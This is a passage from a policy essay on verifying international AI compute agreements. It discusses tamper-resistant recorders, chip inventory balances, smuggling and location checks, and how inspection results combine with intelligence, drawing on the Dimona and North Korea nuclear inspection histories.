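Random selection can help both sides check devices that are too complicated to design together. Suppose the inspectors' government supplies 60 identical recorders. The host picks 20 at random to take apart and installs the other 40. If six of the 60 contain a spying part, the host has a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of them to take apart. If only one does, the chance is one in three, but the inspectors' government can't control whether the host installs that one or where. Inspectors can also remove installed recorders at random to check whether the host has altered them. Cankaya recommends making the optical parts easy to swap, so either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

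Dismantling finds only what a laboratory can recognize. The host gets further protection from strict limits on what a device can send out, and both of the Cankaya designs rely on these limits more than on trust in the device. For a network recorder, they work roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors' recorder computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out through a single optical fiber.
2. A splitter on that fiber gives the host a copy. The host computes the same hashes from its own records and checks that nothing else is leaving.
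3. The recorder might still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses. The host's equipment therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh pulses at times the recorder does not control.
4. The host could now alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspectors' equipment, which compares it with the original.

Each government has to trust its own electronics and the glass splitters, which have no circuitry and can be examined by both sides under a microscope. The recorder also overwrites parts of the traffic that could hide messages, such as arbitrary numbers in the labels on each packet of data. The replacements must be random and chosen by neither side, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the recorder combines the two.

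The host could still attack the recorder physically. But switching it off would interrupt the stream of hashes, so the host would have to make it produce convincing false hashes without the guards noticing or the cameras recording the tampering.

Limits on output matter most in the audit room, where the inspectors' equipment handles the host's models. Normally, only the hashes checked there would leave the room. But a dishonest machine could deliberately disagree with the others, and Cankaya notes that each such fault can leak one bit of information. If the parties tolerated one unexplained fault a day, up to 365 bits could leak in a year. Even that might be too many, since an encryption key often has 256 bits.

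### Cost, delay and security

A host may object to the expense. Cankaya expects hosts to accept the added equipment only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If each accelerator in the invented facility costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, the hardware is worth $4 billion. The 1 percent figure is a target rather than a cost estimate, but it would allow $40 million, or about $114,000 for each of the 350 groups of racks, and that money would also have to cover the audit room. This budget seems plausible for recorders at the edge of each group, though recorders on the fast links inside a training cluster could cost far more.

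Recorders can also slow the work down. The design by Cankaya and colleagues holds data and releases it on a fixed schedule, in windows of around 10 milliseconds, to keep anyone from hiding messages in the timing of traffic. A chatbot user would not notice the delay, but accelerators in a training run exchange results far more often, and the same delay on their links could badly hurt performance. Recorders on those links would have to copy the traffic without holding it up.

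The longer delay is the wait for working equipment. Harack and colleagues think that states could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but they acknowledge many unanswered questions about doing so at scale, so the estimate is probably optimistic. An agreement need not wait for every instrument, since meters, seals and cameras are already available and could be installed first. Until recorders were ready, the parties would have to accept knowing more about how much computing a site did than about its purpose.

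Security is the most serious objection, because a rival's equipment inside a data center could let in spies or saboteurs. The output limits guard against a device that tries to send secrets out, but not against a corrupt inspector who carries them out. For that risk, Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another. He also admits his account of possible attacks is underdeveloped and asks security specialists to correct it. Until hostile testers have tried to break a working prototype, a host has good reason to keep such equipment away from its most sensitive models.

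Instruments will also raise false alarms. If inspectors check 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a technical fault, they will see about 110 innocent failures a year. Treating every failure as cheating would wreck the agreement, but if inspectors dismiss them all, a cheating host can blame technical faults. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on how much more the host must disclose as an investigation continues. The Dimona visits had no such procedure, so nobody had to resolve the mismatch in the 1967 team's plutonium figures.

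## Checking a visit against intelligence and chip supply records

Meters, seals and network recorders cover only the halls where inspectors have installed them. To learn whether a host has other halls or other chips, inspectors need information from outside the site, such as a seller's records, satellite images or accounts from people who have worked there. The United States had some such information about Dimona in the 1960s, but little of it seems to have reached the visiting teams, and officials tended to discount it.

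### The uranium account of 1966

According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report, the 1966 team's uranium balance listed 40.96 tonnes received: 17.56 tonnes as finished fuel pieces from France, 20.4 tonnes in French concentrate, and 3 tonnes in concentrate from a pilot plant in Haifa.

| Where the uranium was | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| In the reactor | 7.81 |
| Used fuel in the storage pool | 1.66 |
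| New fuel stored in the reactor building | 8.39 |
| Uranium metal building | 9.76 |
| Fuel fabrication building | 10.19 |
| Laboratories | 0.54 |
| Waste | 1.48 |
| Losses | 1.15 |
| Total | 40.98 |

The two totals agree to within 0.05 percent, which is suspiciously close for an account that includes 1.15 tonnes of losses, which nobody can count or weigh. Operators often estimate losses by subtracting everything they can find from what they received. If Dimona's staff did that, the account would have balanced no matter what had happened to the missing tonne.

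A more serious problem is the Argentine purchase, which appeared on neither side of the account. If the uranium concentrate was pure oxide, it was about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 80 to 100 tonnes would contain 68 to 85 tonnes of uranium. If Argentina delivered all of it, Israel had acquired at least 109 to 126 tonnes of uranium, and the Dimona account covered 33 to 38 percent of that. The site's books could therefore balance and still leave out most of the country's uranium.

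The team saw the gap but was "convinced" that the Argentine uranium had not gone to Dimona, partly because the site's director, Tulipman, acted as though he had never heard of the purchase. In June 1966 an Israeli Foreign Ministry official, Moshe Bitan, suggested that the technicians might not know because only "higher officials" did. National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013) considers it unlikely that Tulipman lacked full knowledge of such an important supply.

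### How the sale came to light

Canadian intelligence discovered the Argentine sale in the spring of 1964 and told the British. The Canadians were reluctant to tell the Americans, who had refused to share the results of their recent visit to Dimona. The Americans were skeptical when they got the report, partly because Argentina's official bulletin listed no exports to Israel. By July the Canadians had come to doubt their source.

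The National Security Archive's documents show that the American embassy in Buenos Aires confirmed in September that Argentina had authorized the sale of 100 tons of uranium to Israel for at least $15 a kilogram, or roughly $1.5 million in all. Argentina had also announced an earlier sale of 10 tonnes in 1962, although Israel had asked it to keep quiet. Checking the buyer was much harder than checking the seller. In October 1965, the embassy in Tel Aviv reported that it had no information on Israeli uranium imports and could think of no way to get any except a high-level inquiry to the Foreign Ministry.

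But the seller could not say where the uranium had gone. Its contracts required peaceful use but no reports or inspections. In June 1966 Ambassador Barbour asked Foreign Minister Abba Eban about the uranium, and Eban promised to inquire. Historians have not found a reply. American officials therefore knew roughly how much uranium was unaccounted for at Dimona, but not where to look for it.

### Intelligence and the visiting teams

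The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, made up of American agencies that studied foreign nuclear programs, wrote on 2 December 1960 that the Dimona project included a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American intelligence report to say so unequivocally. A week later Reichardt (1960), the Atomic Energy Commission's director of intelligence, listed research, plutonium and electric power as possible purposes of the complex. By October 1964 a national intelligence estimate described the lack of a separation plant as a "major deficiency" in any Israeli weapons program. Burr and Cohen cannot explain what happened to the earlier finding, unless officials let only a few people know of it.

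The visits probably weakened suspicions that Dimona had a hidden reprocessing plant. According to Haaretz, after the January 1964 visit the Atomic Energy Commission told the U.S. Intelligence Board that the team believed it had inspected all significant facilities at the site. Analysts who accepted this had less reason to look for a plant, and the next team arrived sharing their assumption that none existed. Each group could treat the other's view as support for its own, though neither had seen the underground floors.

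In April 1964 Alan Goodison of the British Foreign Office also warned, citing recent intelligence, that Israel already had facilities for separating plutonium. The British embassy in Tel Aviv asked what the evidence was. By August, Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff saw "little evidence" for a separation plant at Dimona. It is not clear what intelligence Goodison had seen, or whether it came from the same source as the American report of 1960.

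Some of the separation between spies and inspectors was deliberate. The National Security Archive records that John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Israel, had orders not to contact the visiting teams. The separation was not complete, since Kintner remembered the CIA showing his team overhead photographs. Keeping Hadden away may have protected his sources and kept the scientists from looking like spies, but it also meant that the official best placed to hear rumors about Dimona could not pass them to the teams before their visits.

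Those rumors became specific in February 1967, when the embassy in Tel Aviv reported claims from Israeli sources that Israel had completed or was about to complete a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor had run at full capacity, and that Israel could have a weapon in six to eight weeks. Hughes (1967), who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, assessed these claims on 9 March in *Nuclear Developments*. He could neither prove nor disprove them, and he had no physical evidence or first-hand observation to support them. But he found them plausible, and he noted that the missing Argentine uranium gave Israel a reasonable chance of making weapons-grade plutonium undetected.

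Hughes also considered the sources of the claims, many of which seem to have come through a committee of Israelis, mostly professors, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1961. He thought they were biased and outside the government's inner circle, but that they might have relatives or professional contacts at Dimona. He recommended cultivating them for more specific information, which seems right for sources with both a motive and access.

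His technical reasoning was weaker, because he took the clean visit of April 1966 as his starting point. He allowed that Israel might have installed a small plant since then, handling perhaps 100 kilograms of used fuel a day. Another report described a plant handling 250 kilograms a day, and he said the Israelis could not have concealed one that large in the complex the inspectors had seen. He was comparing the claim with a list of buildings that left out six underground floors. Even the smaller plant would have been enough, because a reactor using 27 tonnes of uranium a year, the rate estimated earlier for weapons-grade production at 39 megawatts, discharges only about 74 kilograms a day.

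Officials closer to the visits were more doubtful. Notes in *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1967), describe their reaction. The State Department's Near East bureau was inclined to view the reports "with reservations". Barbour welcomed this caution and said his impression was that Dimona was "not running at full blast". Hughes doubted the figure of six to eight weeks and preferred an official estimate of about two years for making a weapon. Israel assembled its first devices some 16 weeks after the embassy's report, so the professors' timing was wrong, but much closer than the official estimate.

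Hughes wrote that only another inspection could settle whether Dimona had a separation plant, and the team arrived six weeks later. Cohen and Burr say it is unknown what the team had learned about his memorandum. The team asked about Saint-Gobain by name, so somebody may have told it to ask about the company. But Saint-Gobain had built France's own separation plant, so any specialist might have thought of it. Either way, the team's report recorded the Israeli denial and ruled out a plant. An inspector who knew that an Israeli source had placed the plant at Dimona might have asked for more than an answer, such as a look beneath the floors.

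### North Korea in 1992

The IAEA combined the two kinds of evidence much better in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took smears in its separation plant at Yongbyon, and laboratories measured the plutonium's age. Plutonium-241 turns into americium at roughly 5 percent a year, and separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount of new americium shows when the plutonium was last separated. The smears pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years, which contradicted the declaration.

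American satellite images showed two nearby sites that seemed to hold waste from such work and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. The United States gave the images to the IAEA, and in February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, formally requested access to both sites. The smears had shown that the declaration was false, and the images indicated where inspectors might find the missing evidence. The case would have been weaker with only one of them, since a waste site can have an innocent explanation and a wrong date might be a laboratory error.

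North Korea refused access and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated by then, and estimates ranged from a small amount to enough for one or two bombs. The evidence could not compel North Korea to admit inspectors, but it ensured that other governments knew what the country was refusing to show. At Dimona in 1967, by contrast, the hosts could refuse smears and still receive a clean report.

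The practice has since become routine. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) explains that, roughly once a year, the IAEA compares what each state reports with what inspectors find and with all other information, including open sources and information from other states. States can also voluntarily report their trade in uranium concentrate to the agency. If Argentina and Israel had both made similar reports in 1963, the shipment would have appeared in two sets of records. Baker notes, however, that national intelligence agencies choose which tips to give the inspectors.

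### Building a chip balance

A chip balance works like the uranium account, but it counts accelerators across a whole country instead of uranium at one site. Inspectors start with the last verified stock, add the accelerators the country has since made or imported, subtract those it has exported or destroyed, and compare the result with what they find. The figures below are for an invented country that contains the invented facility.

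| Entry | Accelerators | Who could confirm it besides the host |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the last count | 400,000 | Inspectors who made that count |
| Made in the country | + 60,000 | Foreign suppliers of memory and equipment |
| Imported | + 200,000 | Manufacturers and exporting governments |
| Exported | − 30,000 | Importing governments |
| Destroyed | − 20,000 | Inspectors who watched |
| Expected stock | 610,000 | |
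| Found at declared sites | 600,000 | Inspectors, by sampling |
| Missing | 10,000 | |

The missing 10,000 chips would fill the undeclared hall that inspectors had been trying to find by measuring floors and tracing pipes. The chip balance shows that the chips exist, even if the hall is under a mountain with its own power supply, but not where they are.

Small errors in the trade figures could also produce a gap of 10,000. If the import figure were 5 percent too high, no accelerators would be missing. Serial numbers can resolve this because accelerators are separate objects. If manufacturers report the serial number of each one, inspectors can identify which 10,000 are missing and ask the host about them. Even an honest uranium account, by contrast, never balances exactly, because some of the material stays behind in the furnaces and acid baths used to process it.

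Inspectors should check the entry for destroyed chips with particular care because, as with the losses at Dimona, the host can use it to account for anything it can't explain. A host that wanted to hide 10,000 accelerators could report them as scrap. Inspectors should count a chip as destroyed only if they witnessed the destruction or received the remains, and should treat any other chip reported destroyed as still in use.

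Krawec suggests an AI version of the inventory lists that nuclear sites submit, covering chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Companies would send these lists to an authority in confidence. Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now because no existing authority could require them. But manufacturers already keep sales records, so a few exporting countries could start counting the equipment supplied before any host agreed to declare what it holds.

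### Smuggled chips and location checks

If a company in one country buys accelerators and secretly sends them to a second, the second country's records show no import, and its chip balance still adds up. The shortage is in the first country, so the chips there have to be counted too. This is presumably why the alleged Southeast Asian scheme needed dummy servers. A balance therefore works best if the countries that chips pass through take part, even if no one suspects them of training AI models.

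The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would fill one hall of the invented facility, and the median would more than fill the entire facility. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the alleged Southeast Asian scheme would contain about 62,500 accelerators, though presumably fewer reached China.

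Location checks could show where a chip is after its sale. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which requires a secret key stored only in that chip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. An owner can delay a reply but can't make light travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has copied the key.

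Querying a chip over the internet to find its location can distinguish between distant countries, but not between a declared hall and the basement below it. A smuggled accelerator that its new owner keeps offline will not respond at all, so a rule would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to ask the original buyer to produce the chip.

As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so voluntary software mainly helps honest buyers prove where their chips are. Buyers may also distrust location tracking. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold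 in China, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

### Domestic production and remote rental

Import records are little help in estimating the chip supply of a country that makes its own accelerators. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry analysts expected several times as many. An estimate that was too low by even 100,000 chips would miss enough to equip the hypothetical facility.

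Inspectors could help check a factory's reported chip output by comparing it with the factory's memory purchases. Advanced accelerators use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which has come from three companies, two South Korean and one American. If each chip needs eight stacks, a factory that reports making 60,000 accelerators should have used about 480,000 stacks. Purchases of 640,000 would leave enough for another 20,000 chips. This check stops working if the host can make its own memory or has a large stockpile. Inspectors would then need access to the chip factories, whose owners may be even more secretive than those of data centers.

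A company in one country can rent accelerators in another over the internet, which gets around the balance without hiding any chips. The chips are in the right place, with the right serial numbers, and the balance for both countries is correct. A limit on the chips a state holds would not cover computing that its companies rent abroad unless the agreement counted chips by who uses them as well as by where they are.

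Billing records are a better place to look. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million accelerator-hours on accelerators like those in the invented facility, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A cloud company would notice a customer that size and could report it. If the customer divided the work among many accounts or companies, somebody would have to combine the records, and those companies might be in countries outside the agreement.

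### Searching for unknown sites

Satellite images can reveal an undeclared site. In 1960, photographs of the construction at Dimona, probably taken by British and American military attachés, clearly showed the reactor's dome, which undermined Israel's claim that the site was a textile factory. But photographs could not show the underground separation plant.

A search for data centers faces the same limit, and it must also sort through many innocent buildings. Suppose a country has 20,000 industrial buildings that could each hold a 15-megawatt hall. If analysts wrongly flag only 1 percent of them, they get 200 false leads and perhaps one real one. An agency can't send inspectors to 200 warehouses on such weak evidence. If utility records show that only 20 of the 200 draw enough power, and the chip balance shows that 10,000 accelerators are missing, a short series of visits starts to look reasonable.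 Satellite estimates of power are too rough to rule out the other buildings, but the agency only needs them to help decide which sites to visit first.

Someone on the inside can shorten the search much more. Henry Gomberg, an American scientist who visited Israel but not as an inspector, was one of the people whose reports alerted Washington to Dimona in 1960. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, he "discovered" the project while he was a guest of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, and the US embassy in Paris reported his preliminary findings on 26 November.

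None of the visiting teams could report where the entrance to the separation plant was. Vanunu, who had worked inside the plant, revealed that it was in a building the Israelis called a laundry, near the reactor, according to the National Security Archive. The American team of January 1964 listed a laundry among the buildings it did not have time to enter. The documents don't establish that it was the same building. If it was, and someone like Vanunu had spoken to the Americans that winter, the team could have gone there first.

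Mordechai Vanunu spoke publicly about twenty years after the plant began work, which is far too late for most agreements. If 150 people at a time knew about the plant, then, very roughly, there was one public disclosure in around 3,000 person-years. A secret training project with 300 people would accumulate 300 person-years in a year, so at the same rate the chance that somebody would speak publicly in that year is about 10 percent. One case can't establish a rate, and the Israeli professors' warning of 1967 suggests that information was leaking earlier in less public ways.

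Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he served 18 years in prison, which would discourage other witnesses. An agreement could make them more likely to come forward by giving them a confidential channel to inspectors and a safe country to live in afterwards. It could also forbid states from punishing anyone who reports a violation, though a state that was already cheating might well ignore that rule.

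### What each source adds

The value of combining sources depends on how often a cheating host would pass each check. Consider 1,000 hosts, of which 300 are cheating, so that before any check the chance that a given host is cheating is 30 percent. The rates here are invented, but they reflect how easily a host can prepare for each kind of check:

- A guided visit finds nothing wrong at 95 percent of cheating hosts and 99 percent of honest ones.
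- A chip balance comes out clean for 40 percent of cheating hosts and 90 percent of honest ones.
- A short-notice visit with independent instruments clears 30 percent of cheating hosts and 95 percent of honest ones.

| After this check | Cheating hosts still clean | Honest hosts still clean | Chance that a clean host is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Guided visit | 285 | 693 | 29% |
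| Chip balance | 114 | 624 | 15% |
| Short-notice measured visit | 34 | 593 | 5% |

A guided visit reveals almost nothing about cheating because nearly every host passes it. Six clean reports would lower the estimated chance of cheating only from 30 to 25 percent, even if the visits were independent. The Dimona visits were not independent, because each team relied on the same wrong assumption and the host controlled each visit in much the same way.

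The same condition applies to the other checks. If the chip balance uses the host's own import list and scrap figures, a host that prepared a false list for the visit can reuse it, and will pass the balance as often as an honest host does. The chance that the host is cheating then stays at 29 percent, even after two clean results. To lower it to 15 percent, inspectors need import figures from the manufacturers or exporting governments, which the host can't alter.

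Of the 978 hosts that pass the guided visit, 171 cheating hosts and 69 honest ones fail the chip balance. The probability that a failing host is cheating is therefore about 71 percent, which is high enough to justify a demanding inspection but too low to conclude that it is. If inspectors respond with another guided visit and find nothing, the probability drops only to 70 percent. Washington made roughly this mistake in 1967. Hughes had plausible reports of a separation plant and asked for an inspection to resolve them, but the kind of visit that followed could hardly change the probability that they were true.

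The order of the checks matters in practice, though it doesn't change the arithmetic. If the chip balance has a gap of 10,000 chips, inspectors can look for a hall of about 140 racks, and they may learn where to look from a satellite image or a witness. If they visit before the intelligence arrives, they may have to come back, and the host will have had time to respond.

### Sources, planted tips and unequal powers

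Intelligence agencies have good reasons not to share what they know with inspectors. If a team walks straight to a hidden room, the host will wonder who told it and may have only a few suspects. The identity of the Canadians' source on the Argentine sale was still secret when the National Security Archive published its documents almost fifty years later. States also use intelligence to bargain. The Canadians hesitated to help a government that would not share its findings from Dimona.

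Inspectors can hide a tip among random choices. On a site of 200 buildings, they might pick nine at random and one because of a tip, without saying which was which. But a host hiding a violation in one building would probably still suspect a leak, because a random draw of ten would include that building only 5 percent of the time. The method protects sources better if inspectors draw large samples and visit often. Any source in serious danger should leave the country before the visit.

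Tips can also be false. A rival could invent one to get inspectors into a competitor's most advanced site. A host might plant one about an empty building so that the failed search would discredit a later, genuine tip. The best protection is to let a tip justify a visit but never use it to justify a finding. The weight given to a tip should depend on how often that kind of source has been right.

Inspectors can also easily count the same tip twice. In June 1964 the British heard that American intelligence had information confirming the Canadian report on Argentina, and within days they learned that the Canadians now doubted their own report. An agency that hears a rumor from three governments has only one source if all three got it from the same informant. Inspectors can't always find out where a report started, because governments conceal their sources, so they should assume that similar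 reports share an origin unless there is some sign that they don't.

The hardest problem may be that a few countries have most of the satellites and spies. Other members of an agreement would have to trust them for much of the evidence, and a powerful state could give inspectors tips about its rivals while withholding them about its friends. American officials at times treated evidence about Israel somewhat like this. In 1967 they had plenty of reasons to be suspicious but little wish for a confrontation.

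Commercial satellite images and public records would reduce the imbalance, because a small country could check them itself. Krawec proposes a public database of open sources on AI, modeled on one at the IAEA that gathers new material twice a day for analysts to check. It could include shipping data for computing equipment, patents, company announcements and leaks. An independent group could start it without permission from any government or company. Its coverage would be incomplete, and a careful host would keep a secret hall out of the news.
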